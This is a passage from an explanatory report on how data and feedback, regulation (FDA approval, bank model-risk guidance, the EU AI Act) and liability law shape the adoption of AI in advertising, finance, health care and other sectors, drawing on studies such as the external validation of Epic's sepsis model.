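Here p is the current rate of the outcome, such as clicks or deaths, and δ is the size of the change the organization wants to detect. The 16 gives the experiment an 80 percent chance of detecting a change of that size and a 5 percent risk of reporting a change when there is none.

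The table applies the formula to an ad platform that hopes to raise its click rate by a twentieth and a hospital that hopes to cut deaths from sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, by the same proportion.

| | Ad platform | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Current rate, p | 1% of views lead to a click | 15% of sepsis patients die |
| Change to detect, δ | 0.05 percentage points | 0.75 percentage points |
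| Cases needed per arm, n | About 634,000 | About 36,000 |
| Cases available | 10 million views a day | 2,000 patients a year |
| Time to fill both arms | About 3 hours | About 36 years |

The hospital needs far fewer cases than the advertiser, because a sepsis patient is more likely to die than a person shown an ad is to click on it. But the cases arrive so slowly that its experiment takes about 100,000 times as long. The hospital would replace the software many times before the experiment ended.

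Fifty hospitals of the same size would finish the test in about nine months if they pooled their data, used the same system and recorded deaths in the same way. A small advertiser with 10,000 views a day would need about four months to run the click test alone, but the platform combines data from all its advertisers, so each benefits from the others' results. Hospitals have no equivalent platform that collects all their results by default.

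The size of the effect matters even more. If the new system cut sepsis deaths by 20 percent instead of 5, one hospital would need about 2,300 patients per arm and could finish in a little over two years. An effect four times as large needs a sixteenth as many patients. Slow feedback is therefore a bigger obstacle to small improvements than to large ones. Ad platforms can collect hundreds of small gains a year, each too small for a single hospital to detect.

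Both examples are simplified. The same person may see an ad several times, so views are not fully independent. A hospital would need ethical approval, and its staff might treat all patients differently after seeing the new system's warnings. The hospital's complications probably widen the gap between the two examples.

### Data in the other sectors

Sectors' data differ in more than the number of cases. An organization also needs reliable labels, which are records of the right answers. It needs them quickly, in a format that matches other organizations' records, and with permission to use them.

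| Use | Label | Typical feedback delay | Main obstacle to pooling data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing an ad | Click or purchase | Seconds to days | Privacy rules and limits on tracking |
| Detecting card fraud | Customer disputes the charge | Days to weeks | Competition and bank secrecy |
| Granting a loan | Borrower repays or defaults | Months to years | No outcome for rejected applicants |
| Treating a patient | Recovery, complication or death | Days to years | Scattered records and privacy law |
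| Teaching a student | No agreed measure | Weeks to decades | Disagreement about goals, and student privacy |
| Identifying a military target | Later confirmation, if any | Often unknown | Classification |

Finance has examples of both fast and slow feedback. Card payments follow common message formats, and customers have a good reason to report charges they did not make. Card issuers were using neural networks to detect fraud by the early 1990s. A lender, however, may wait years to learn whether a borrower will repay, and by then the economy may have changed. The lender also never finds out whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid.

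Lenders have used automated credit scores for decades, even though they may wait years to learn whether a loan is repaid. A long feedback delay evidently doesn't prevent automation when the outcome is clear and the records are standardized. Credit bureaus collect repayment histories from many lenders in a common form, so a new lender can use a score based on millions of old loans. But the delay means a model that has stopped working takes longer to correct.

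Health care has plenty of data, but little of it is in one place. A family doctor, two hospitals, a pharmacy and an insurer may each hold part of a patient's history. When a patient moves to another hospital, the first may never learn how the treatment turned out. Hospitals can record the same test under different names or in different units, and privacy law restricts who may combine the records. Medical images are a partial exception, since scanners generally store them in a shared format called DICOM.

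In education, the hardest part is labeling which outcomes count as success. A tutoring program can count correct answers immediately, but a student who gets the right answer with the program's help may not be able to find it alone. Test scores arrive later and measure only some of what schools are for. Parents, teachers and governments also disagree about how much weight to give to knowledge, grades, good behavior and later earnings, and more data cannot resolve that disagreement.

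Armed forces have enormous collections of images and sensor readings, but much of this data is classified and sits on separate networks, even though Pentagon leaders have ordered the services to share more of it. The data is also hard to label, because an analyst may never learn whether a blurred shape was a missile launcher or a truck. Enemies who discover what the software looks for will change their camouflage. Maintenance and logistics have much better feedback, because an engine either fails or keeps running. If better feedback brings earlier success, AI in defense should succeed at predicting repairs sooner than at identifying targets.

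### A sepsis model that spread without good feedback

A tool can spread even when feedback is weak. Epic, which sells electronic health record software, included a sepsis prediction model in its product. The model used data hospitals already stored in the software, so adding it was relatively easy. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it before independent researchers published a thorough test.

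Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the Epic Sepsis Model on the records of 27,697 patients with 38,455 hospital stays. Sepsis occurred in 7 percent of the stays. The model's area under the curve was 0.63, substantially worse than its developer had reported. This score measures how often a model assigns a higher risk to a patient who develops sepsis than to one who does not. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, reports that the model missed two-thirds of the sepsis patients and often raised false alarms.

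Epic disputed the findings, partly over how sepsis cases were labeled. Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, which hospitals assign to get paid. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a member of the research team considers those codes too imprecise to show when sepsis began, though without calling Epic's analysis wrong. A warning that arrives after a doctor has already noticed the infection is worth little. Advertising has no comparable dispute about whether a person clicked on an ad.

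Those results describe the version in use at the time. The health news site STAT reported that Epic revised the model in 2022, changing how it defined the onset of sepsis and recommending that hospitals train it on their own patients before using it. Local training addresses a weakness found in a later study at several hospital systems. The original model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. More than half of American hospitals were using Epic's tool by then. The 2021 study is therefore poor evidence about sepsis software in 2026, but good evidence of how far a hospital tool can spread before anyone outside the company knows how well it works.

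It also adds to Bresnahan's argument by showing that a tool that fits easily into existing software can spread quickly whether or not it works, because easy installation lowers C without raising V. An ad platform that installed an equally weak model would probably notice within a day and remove it. Hospitals could have checked the model's predictions against old records, as the Michigan researchers did with data from a single health system. Finding out whether its warnings save lives is much harder and would require sample sizes like those in the earlier table.

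### What happens when advertisers lose data

If data explains much of advertising's early success, ads should become less effective when advertisers have less of it. This has been tested more than once, when privacy rules limited the data advertisers could use.

In *Privacy Regulation and Online Advertising* (2011), Avi Goldfarb and Catherine Tucker studied European rules that restricted the tracking of web users in the 2000s. They used data from thousands of campaigns in which randomly chosen people saw an ad and others didn't, and both groups were asked whether they intended to buy the product. After the rules took effect, the ads' influence on purchase intentions fell by about 65 percent in Europe relative to other countries. The loss was greater on general sites, such as news sites, than on specialized ones. That supports the data explanation, because advertisers can infer what visitors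 to a travel site want without tracking them. However, the study measured stated intentions rather than purchases, and the ads predate today's automated campaigns.

The second test came from Apple, which since April 2021 has required iPhone apps to ask permission before they track users across other companies' apps and websites. Many users refused, so Meta often could not tell whether someone who saw an ad on Facebook later bought the product elsewhere. Meta lost these labels as well as information for targeting ads. It estimated that the change would reduce its 2022 revenue by about $10 billion.

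*Estimating the Value of Offsite Tracking Data to Advertisers*, by Nils Wernerfelt, Anna Tuchman and colleagues, reports an experiment covering more than 70,000 advertisers on Facebook and Instagram. The experiment compared ads that used data from outside Meta's apps with ads that did not. Without the outside data, the typical cost of gaining one additional customer rose by about a third, and small advertisers lost the most. This result is more persuasive than Meta's reported gains because it counts customers the ads actually brought in, although the researchers depended on Meta's cooperation.

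Meta continued to automate advertising after Apple's change reduced the data it received. It launched its Advantage+ shopping campaigns in 2022, a year after the change, and its revenue grew again in 2023 after a small decline. Advertisers could directly observe fewer purchases, so they had more reason to rely on Meta's predictions. Meta still had data on everything users did inside its own apps, which smaller competitors could not match.

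European regulators have continued to restrict personalized ads. Meta (2025) warned investors that further changes to its "less personalized ads" option could significantly reduce its European revenue. The company then agreed with the European Commission on changes to begin in early 2026 (Meta, 2026). Meta's worldwide ad revenue kept growing by more than 25% a year, but it could easily have done so despite a loss in Europe.

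Data therefore has a large effect on how well ads work and a smaller one on whether advertisers automate. The imaginary advertiser in the first section captured $900,000 a year from a tool that cost $10,000. If lost data cut that value by 65 percent, the advertiser would still gain $305,000 after costs, so under the adoption rule it would still automate. The hospital's tool would lose money if its value fell by only 7 percent.

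## Approval before use or supervision during use: healthcare and finance

In the United States, a company that sells software for reading medical scans usually needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before any hospital can use it. A bank that builds a model to catch card fraud needs no such permission. Its own staff test the model, and government examiners may ask about it later. Prior approval puts most of the cost and delay before anyone has benefited from the tool, while supervision spreads the cost over the years of use.

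The two systems also divide the cost differently. Suppose approval, including the studies behind it, costs a software company $6 million. If 600 hospitals buy the tool, approval adds $10,000 to the price each one pays, but if the tool is for a rare disease and only 20 hospitals buy it, approval adds $300,000. If 60 banks each spend $100,000 testing a fraud model, the total is also $6 million, but each bank can start using the model as soon as it finishes its own test. Prior approval therefore costs much more per user for specialized tools than for common ones, and nobody can start using a tool until it is approved.

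### A diagnostic tool at the FDA

The company must first find out whether its software is a medical device, since the FDA has no authority over software that isn't. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded several kinds of software from that category. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) lists software for running a health care facility, encouraging a healthy lifestyle, keeping patient records, and storing or displaying certain data. Some software that advises doctors is also exempt. A program that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina is clearly a device, because it analyzes a medical image to make a diagnosis.

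The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk, and most AI devices are in the middle one. Devices have three main routes to market. The counts in the table come from *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026).

| Route | When a company uses it | What the company must show | AI devices, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | A similar device is already on the market | The new device is "substantially equivalent" to the old one | 1,553 |
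| De Novo | No similar device exists, and the risk is low to moderate | The device is reasonably safe and effective, given suitable controls | 40 |
| Premarket approval | The risk is high | Clinical evidence of safety and effectiveness | 21 |

Software for diabetic eye disease has used two of these routes. In 2018 the FDA used the De Novo route to authorize IDx-DR, the first device to diagnose the disease without a doctor interpreting the images. Its maker had tested it on 900 patients at ten clinics. Two years later the maker of a competing device, EyeArt, could use the 510(k) route by comparing its device to IDx-DR, although it still supplied its own trial data. The FDA aims to decide on a 510(k) application within 90 days and a De Novo request within 150, not counting time spent waiting for the company's answers. Companies often need much longer than that to gather the evidence.

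The total of 1,614 devices is up from 1,451 a year earlier. The FDA authorized 6 AI devices in 2015 and 335 in 2025, so prior approval has not prevented rapid growth. About three-quarters of the devices are for radiology, where images are plentiful and largely in one format. The FDA cautions that its list is not exhaustive. The list also counts products rather than how many hospitals use them, so a device with no buyers counts as much as one in wide use.

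Authorization does not show that a device improves patients' health. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registries and medical journals for studies of the devices authorized by December 2025. The search linked only 34 devices to a registered prospective trial, which follows patients forward in time. Three had studies of outcomes such as death, illness or hospital readmission. The search may have missed trials that were unregistered or used another product name, but even several times as many would still be a small number.

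This weakens one possible advantage of prior approval. If hospitals could learn from the FDA's decision how much a tool would help their patients, they would have less reason to wait before adopting it. In practice they learn that the device performs about as well as an older one. They pay for approval through the price of the tool and still have to find out its V for themselves.

Approval also works poorly for software that changes. Ad platforms update their models constantly, but the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and generally requires a new submission for significant changes. A 2022 law lets companies include a predetermined change control plan in their application. The maker of the eye program could say it will retrain the software on photographs from new cameras, and name the test the new version must pass. It could then release that version without another application.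 Adding a different disease would probably fall outside the plan. These plans shorten the delay for updates, but not for the first version.

### Generative AI devices

The FDA had not authorized any device that uses generative AI by September 2026, according to Mesko. A chatbot can make things up and answer the same question in different ways, so it is hard to show that it is equivalent to an older device. In a discussion paper published in August, the FDA (2026) asked how it should assess such products before sale and monitor them afterward.

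The agency is also trying something closer to the way banks work. Its TEMPO pilot lets selected companies offer devices to Medicare patients with chronic diseases while the FDA is still evaluating them. The companies must collect and report data on how the devices perform. The FDA (2026) chose the glucose monitor company Dexcom as the first participant in July and plans to admit up to about ten companies in each of four areas of care. By September it had also admitted generative AI products from Cadence and Limbic, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國FDA推試點計畫 加速生成式AI醫療設備上市* (康, 2026). The pilot has room for only about 40 companies, so it is a small exception to prior approval.

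### When advice to doctors counts as a device

In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on clinical decision support, which is software that helps health professionals make decisions about patients. The Cures Act exempts this software from regulation as a medical device if it meets four criteria. It must not analyze medical images or continuous signals such as a heart tracing. It must work from medical information about the patient or from general medical knowledge. It must offer recommendations to a health professional. The professional must be able to check the basis for those recommendations without relying mainly on the software.

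Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) write in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the largest change concerns the third criterion. Under the 2022 guidance, software was a device if it gave a single answer instead of a list of options, or if it gave a risk score for a specific disease. The FDA now says it will not enforce the device rules against some of these products. For example, a program may estimate a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test without authorization, but a program that predicts a heart attack or stroke in the next 24 hours still needs it. Gonzalez and Newberger point out that the FDA has not said where it draws the line between these two cases.

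The FDA has chosen not to act against these products, but it has not declared them exempt and can reverse that decision. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) describes the change as a softer stance within the same overall approach. A developer that relies on this stance avoids the approval process now but may have to go through it later, after hospitals have built the software into their routines.

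Gonzalez and Newberger also worry that risk scores that haven't been properly validated could endanger patients. The original version of Epic's sepsis model, which missed most cases, spread without FDA authorization. The FDA regards software that raises an alarm for sepsis as a device, and in 2024 it authorized one, the Sepsis ImmunoScore, through the De Novo route. Epic's model had been in hospitals for years by then, because a requirement for prior approval delays only the companies that go through the approval process.

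### Note-taking tools and hospital use

Ambient note-taking tools record the conversation between doctor and patient and draft the medical note for the doctor to check. They generally fall outside the device rules if they only document the visit. If approval were the main obstacle to AI in hospitals, these tools should have spread much faster than diagnostic ones.

Ambient AI tools have spread very fast. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026) finds that 62.6 percent of the 2,784 US hospitals using Epic's records software had adopted one by June 2025. That figure somewhat overstates adoption, because it includes hospitals whose parent health system was still installing the tool or had installed it only at other sites.

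Predictive AI, which estimates risks such as readmission, took longer to reach a similar level. Hospitals have had such tools for decades, but small, rural and independent hospitals are still less likely to use them. ASTP's *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (2025), a brief from the federal office for health technology, reports that 71 percent of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024, up from 66 percent in 2023. Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025* reports that 31.5 percent of hospitals used any generative AI within the patient record in 2024, and another 24.7 percent planned to adopt it within a year.

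But hospitals also use many tools that do need authorization. Becker's Hospital Review's *The AI use case all health systems are adopting* describes a survey of 43 health systems. All of them were adopting ambient notes, but 90 percent had also deployed AI for medical imaging in at least some areas. The tools differed more clearly in how well they worked, with 53 percent of systems reporting a high degree of success with AI for documentation, against 38 percent for predicting patients' risks. The most common barrier was immature tools, cited by 77 percent, followed by financial concerns at 47 percent and regulatory uncertainty at 40 percent. The Scottsdale Institute's *Study Reveals Rapid Adoption of Generative AI for Clinical Documentation* notes that the 43 systems run 14 percent of US hospitals. They are mostly large organizations, which can cope with regulation better than a small rural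 hospital.

Besides needing no approval, note-taking tools save doctors time that they notice on the first day, and doctors can correct a bad draft before it does any harm. In the adoption rule, V is therefore easy to see and qL is low. The FDA's rules also can't explain why adoption varies so widely among hospitals, since the same federal rules apply to all of them. In the ambient study, adoption was 70 percent at nonprofit hospitals and 29 percent at for-profit ones, after adjusting for size, finances and location.

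Approval probably affects which tools exist more than which hospitals use them. Companies have built hundreds of radiology programs that can go through the FDA's 510(k) process, but no authorized chatbot. Note-taking products, meanwhile, have multiplied, and Epic's marketplace listed 12 in June 2025.

### A credit model inside a bank

A 2011 letter known as SR 11-7 was the main US guidance on banks' models until the Federal Reserve and two other banking regulators replaced it on April 17, 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, keeps the earlier letter's basic steps.

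Suppose a bank builds a model to predict which applicants will repay a personal loan. The bank records the model in an inventory, with enough information for others to understand its purpose and risks. The developers test it on loans that were not used to build it, including loans from a later period. People with the expertise and independence to criticize the model then question its assumptions, check its data, and compare its predictions with actual repayments. The regulators call this "effective challenge", and it works only if these people have enough standing in the bank to force a change.

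After launch, the bank keeps comparing the model's predictions with what borrowers do. If the model predicts that 4 percent of a group will default and 6 percent do, the bank may adjust or replace it. A fraud model goes through the same steps, but the bank learns much sooner whether its predictions were right, so it can run an old and a new model on the same payments and quickly see which is better.

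How thoroughly a bank validates a model depends on how much damage the model could do. One that prices a large mortgage portfolio needs a more thorough review than one that predicts how many customers will visit a branch. Banks normally validate a model before first use, but a bank with an urgent need can start earlier if it limits the model's use or monitors it more closely, an option the maker of a medical device doesn't normally have.

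Testing is harder for banks that buy models, because a vendor may refuse to disclose its code or data. Regulators still expect these banks to test the product, so many banks may check the same software. The FDA avoids this duplication by reviewing a device once.

The new guidance is weaker than these steps may suggest. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and examiners will not criticize a bank simply for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices and violations of the law. Other laws also limit how lenders can use models, such as the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which requires lenders to give rejected applicants specific reasons. That is difficult with a model nobody can explain. Some models in finance also need approval before use. Large banks need their supervisors' permission before they use their own models to calculate how much capital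 they must hold, because an error could contribute to the bank's failure.

The regulators left generative AI and AI agents out of the guidance because both are changing quickly. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the regulator of national banks, announces that the agencies will ask the public for information about how banks use them. The FDA is also still asking for comments, but the law allows different things by default in the two sectors, and that matters more here than the number of rules. A bank can use a chatbot under its own controls while the regulators decide, whereas the maker of a medical chatbot that counts as a device has to wait or find a place in a pilot.

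### Use and constraints in British finance

British regulators also supervise most financial models without approving each one before use. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) found that 75 percent of financial firms used AI in 2024, up from 58 percent in 2022, and another 10 percent planned to start within three years. Firms rated 62 percent of their AI uses as low in materiality (importance to the business and its customers) and 16 percent as high, so most uses were in places where an error would do limited damage. Only 2 percent of uses let AI make decisions with no human involvement.

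Firms reported data protection and privacy as the largest regulatory constraint. Next came rules on resilience, cybersecurity and outside suppliers, along with the FCA's Consumer Duty, which requires firms to seek good outcomes for retail customers. None of these rules was written specifically for AI. The largest non-regulatory constraint was the safety and robustness of the models.

A committee of British MPs concluded in January 2026 that firms had "little practical clarity" about how existing rules applied to AI (Maddock-Jones, *FCA, Treasury and BoE failing to manage AI risks to financial markets*). The committee accused the regulators of exposing the public to potentially serious harm. The Bank of England's deputy governor rejected the committee's description of the regulators' approach as "wait and see" (Breeden (2026), *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*).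 Three-quarters of firms adopted AI despite any lack of clarity.

### Three studies of what rules do to adoption

Finance and health care differ in so many ways that comparing them cannot isolate the effect of their rules. Three studies come closer to isolating it, either by comparing different regulations within one industry or by running an experiment.

Ariel Dora Stern, in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), examined FDA approval times for high-risk medical devices. The first device of its kind spent 7.2 months (34 percent) longer in approval than later ones. She estimated that such a delay costs at least 7 percent of the total cost of bringing a high-risk device to market. Technical novelty explained little of the difference. Approval became considerably faster once the FDA published objective guidelines for that kind of device, so much of the delay seems to come from regulators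 and companies working out what evidence is needed. Small companies were less likely to be first with a new kind of device.

For the hospital in the first section, a delay of 7.2 months would turn the yearly surplus of $20,000 into a loss of about $4,500. But the devices Stern studied were riskier than most AI software, and the usual 510(k) route is shorter.

Amalia Miller and Catherine Tucker, in *Privacy Protection and Technology Diffusion* (2009), studied the adoption of electronic health records in American hospitals. Only some states had laws restricting hospitals from disclosing patients' information. By comparing hospitals across states and over time, Miller and Tucker estimated that these laws reduced adoption by more than 24 percent. Their evidence suggests that the laws suppressed a network effect by making it harder for hospitals to exchange records with their neighbors. States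 that pass privacy laws may differ from other states in ways that also affect adoption, but Miller and Tucker found similar results when they tried to correct for this.

Lower adoption of a technology can also lead to more deaths. In a 2011 paper, Miller and Tucker used differences in state privacy laws to estimate that a 10 percent increase in births at hospitals with electronic records led to 16 fewer newborn deaths per 100,000 live births. The estimate does not include the value of privacy to patients, which a legislature would have to weigh against the lives saved.

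*How Would AI Regulation Change Firms' Behavior?* (2019), by Yong Suk Lee, Benjamin Larsen, Michael Webb and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, is the only randomized study of the three. They surveyed more than a thousand American managers and gave some of them information about AI regulation. One group read about a proposed general law, and others about rules from their industry's agency, existing laws that apply to AI, or data privacy law. The information led managers to plan to use AI in about 16 percent fewer business processes and to attach more importance to safety, privacy and discrimination. They also intended to spend more on developing an AI strategy and less on training staff and buying software.

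This experiment shows only what managers said shortly after reading about regulation. Some may have been thinking about the costs for the first time and would have changed their minds after talking to a lawyer. The other two studies measured what companies and hospitals actually did, but neither was about AI. The three results agree, so strict or unsettled rules probably slow adoption, but none of the studies gives a reliable estimate of the effect for AI in hospitals or banks today.

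### The European Union's high-risk list

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, regulates AI according to how it is used. It bans some uses and places its strictest remaining duties on "high-risk" systems, including some used in three of the five sectors.

| Sector | High-risk uses | Not on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | Assessing a person's creditworthiness; pricing life and health insurance | Detecting financial fraud |
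| Education | Deciding admissions, grading, placing students, and monitoring exams for cheating | Most tools for preparing lessons |
| Health care | AI medical devices that need an outside assessment under EU law; emergency triage | Most note-taking and office tools |
| Defense | None | Systems used only for military, defense or national security purposes, which the act excludes entirely |
| Advertising | No general category | Most ad targeting, although the act bans some kinds of manipulation |

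Before selling a high-risk system, the maker must manage its risks, use suitable data, document the design, keep logs, allow for human oversight, and show that the system is accurate and secure. Makers of credit and education systems usually assess their own systems, while many medical devices need a review by an independent body. The act therefore falls between the FDA's approach and the banking regulators'. A lender must also assess how a credit system could affect people's fundamental rights before using it.

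The exception for fraud detection is a small case of differential development, because it exempts a protective use from duties that apply to a closely related model in the same bank. The military exclusion, by contrast, covers dangerous and protective systems alike. It came about because EU countries keep responsibility for national security.

Companies do not yet have to meet these duties. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them, according to *The National Law Review*'s *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from December 2, 2027 (originally August 2026) to uses such as credit scoring and grading, and from August 2, 2028 (originally August 2027) to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Any effect so far comes from companies preparing for the rules.

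The United States has no comparable list. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) examined 684 federal documents about AI, including proposals that never became law. Experts rated finance and health care as highly vulnerable to AI risks, but the documents covered them less than national security and public administration. This does not mean the two sectors are lightly regulated, because the study leaves out most general laws, which matter most to hospitals and banks.

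### Whether clear rules speed adoption by creating trust

Many businesses and officials argue that good regulation speeds adoption, because people will not use AI they do not trust. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), a response to an FDA discussion paper, calls for clearer rules and reports that health care leaders want "sustained trust-building". These are an interested party's views, not evidence, but the argument is plausible because a hospital that could rely on the FDA's judgment would need to do less testing of its own.

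Finance offers some evidence that regulation doesn't only slow AI adoption. *Financial Firms Put AI to Work Across 27 Tasks, Study Finds* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports on a survey of executives at large US companies. At least half of the financial firms used AI in 27 of 75 tasks, compared with 16 tasks for media and advertising and 10 for health care. Advertising is less regulated than finance, so it should have been ahead if regulation only slowed adoption. The article suggests that finance is ahead where rules are clear, data can be checked and results can be measured. But the survey covered only 60 executives, so one or two answers could move a task across the halfway mark. Finance also has good data, and the survey can't separate the effect of that from the effect of clear rules.

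Stern's study is better evidence that clarity helps. Published guidelines sped up approval for devices that needed it anyway. They did so by telling companies what to submit, not by making doctors or patients more trusting. The 40 percent of health systems that named regulatory uncertainty as a barrier may also not know what regulators require.

Miller and Tucker tested the trust argument more directly and found that privacy laws reduced hospitals' adoption of electronic records. The laws could have increased adoption if patients had been avoiding hospitals with electronic records because they feared for their privacy. In a later study of genetic tests for cancer risk, published in 2018, they found that testing increased where patients had control over who else could see the results, and fell where the law required informed consent. Laws against genetic discrimination had little effect. Patients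 seem to have valued a protection that removed a specific fear, and consent forms may have reminded them of such a fear.

Financial incentives can also change the effect of a rule. Idris Adjerid, Alessandro Acquisti and colleagues (2016) studied American networks for exchanging health records. Privacy laws alone tended to hold these networks back, but laws requiring patient consent helped them grow where the state also offered financial incentives. The incentives may have covered the cost of compliance, so the networks could benefit from patients' confidence.

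Rules can build trust and speed adoption, but not reliably. They are most likely to do so when a particular fear is holding people back and the rule addresses it without much burden on the organization adopting the tool. Clearer rules also help when a product needs approval anyway. Neither finding supports the broader claim that more regulation means more adoption.

The AI Act will provide a better test, because from December 2027 European banks will have new duties for their credit models but not for their fraud models. Researchers can compare the two within the same banks before and after that date. If regulation creates enough trust to outweigh the burden of complying, banks' use of AI in lending should grow faster than their use of it against fraud.

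## Liability: who pays when the system is wrong

Liability law determines who pays when an AI system makes a harmful error, and so sets L, the adopter's loss from a costly error, in the adoption rule. An adopter who has to pay has a reason to be careful, or to wait. If the loss instead falls on patients, borrowers or customers, it becomes part of H, the harm to outsiders, and doesn't affect the decision to adopt.

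Injured people usually sue for negligence or product liability. Negligence is carelessness that injures someone. A patient has to prove that the doctor owed a duty of care, breached it, and thereby caused the injury (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026, *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*). The test is what a reasonably careful doctor would have done, so a doctor can be wrong without being negligent. Under product liability, a manufacturer can be liable for a faulty unit, an unsafe design or a missing warning, sometimes even if it took every care. American courts have often treated software as a service, which makes product liability claims harder to bring. A new EU directive expressly treats software as a product, starting with products sold after December 9, 2026.

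### Medicine: following and ignoring advice

If software marks a tumor on a chest scan as harmless and the radiologist agrees, the patient can sue the radiologist for relying on the software. If the software flags the tumor and the radiologist dismisses the warning, the patient can also sue, with the stored warning as evidence.

Some legal scholars argued in 2019 that malpractice law would discourage doctors from following AI, because the law favors standard care. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer tested this claim on 2,000 American adults in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021). Each participant read one version of a case in which chemotherapy harmed a cancer patient. An AI system recommended either the standard dose or one five times as large, and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made that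 decision, so a higher rating means a lower risk of liability. Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment three years later.

| AI's advice and doctor's decision | Rating, 2020 | Rating, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 |
| Unusual dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 |
| Unusual dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 |

Both groups were hardest on the doctor who rejected advice to give standard care. Rejecting unusual advice did not protect the doctor. German courts rely on medical experts instead of juries, so Tacconelli and colleagues also surveyed 248 German doctors. These doctors also thought it more reasonable to accept standard advice than to reject it.

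Tobia and colleagues predicted that the legal incentive to follow AI advice would strengthen as AI use became more common. But the gap between accepting and rejecting standard advice shrank from 1.90 points to 0.71. Differences in wording or in the people surveyed may explain some of the drop, but the prediction has no support so far.

Neither experiment included a doctor who worked without AI. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues that added this comparison. More than 1,300 adults read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. They blamed the radiologist more if AI had found the abnormality than if no AI had been used. According to AZmed, a company that sells radiology software, nearly three-quarters sided against a radiologist whom the AI had contradicted.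 AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that participants judged the radiologist less harshly when told how often the AI was wrong.

In the team's 2026 follow-up, nearly 75 percent of participants found a breach of duty when the radiologist had read the scan once, compared with 53 percent when the radiologist had read it twice. AJMC (2026) cautions that a second reading may not help if the AI also misses the abnormality. A second reading also takes time that the software might have saved.

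AI can increase a radiologist's legal risk from each ignored warning and still reduce the total risk. Suppose a radiologist working alone misses ten tumors a year, and a jury would blame the radiologist for six of them. With AI, the radiologist misses five. The AI flagged two of these, and the chance of blame for each is 75 percent. The AI also missed the other three, and the chance of blame for each is 50 percent. The expected number of lost cases therefore falls from six to three. A tool that caught few extra tumors but left a record of many ignored warnings could instead raise that number.

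All these participants decided online, without hearing rival experts or discussing the case with other jurors. Most real claims settle before trial, although settlements depend partly on what lawyers expect a jury to do.

Some AI makers take on liability themselves. Digital Diagnostics makes IDx-DR, the eye-screening system that the FDA authorized to diagnose without a doctor. The company accepts responsibility for the system's diagnoses when clinics use it as directed, and carries malpractice insurance. The clinic remains responsible for its own mistakes, such as losing a result.

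This arrangement makes sense because no doctor at the clinic interprets the images. It also spreads the risk. Suppose one screening in 50,000 leads to a $1 million payment. A clinic that screens 500 people a year would expect one claim a century, but that claim could ruin it. A maker with 1,000 clinics of that size would expect ten claims a year and could cover them by adding $20 to the price of each screening. The maker can also correct the software after the first claim, which a clinic cannot do.

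### Finance: refused loans and stolen cards

A lender's model might wrongly treat a gap in an applicant's work history from parental leave as a sign that she will not repay. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by sex, race, age and several other characteristics. A lender that violates the act owes the applicant her actual losses and up to $10,000 in punitive damages, even if it bought the model from someone else.

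The duty to give reasons for a refusal makes such errors easier to find. If the refusal letter names "length of employment", the applicant can reply that the record is wrong. A lender using a simple score can list the items that lowered the applicant's score the most, but one using a complex model has to estimate how much each input lowered the result, for example by changing one input at a time.

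In July 2025 the student lender Earnest paid $2.5 million to settle claims by Massachusetts that its AI model disadvantaged Black, Hispanic and noncitizen applicants and that the company gave inaccurate reasons for rejecting applicants. Since 2025 federal regulators have been pulling back from cases about unequal effects where there is no proof of intent, so lenders' legal risk increasingly depends on which state they lend in.

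Liability discourages opaque credit models, but it encourages fraud detection. US law limits a cardholder's loss from unauthorized credit card charges to $50, so banks and merchants bear nearly all of the loss. A bank therefore saves its own money when it blocks a stolen card. In the adoption rule, the law raises s, the captured share, for a protective use. That helps explain why card issuers adopted neural networks so early.

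Britain has extended this approach to customers who are tricked into sending money themselves. Since October 2024, banks have had to refund most of these victims up to £85,000, and the sending and receiving banks split the cost. Many of the scams start on social media, but the platforms do not have to contribute.

### Advertising: platform immunity and scam ads

In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 generally bars courts from treating an online platform as the publisher of what other people post, including ads. Someone who loses money to a fake investment ad can sue the fraudster, if the fraudster can be found, but usually not the platform.

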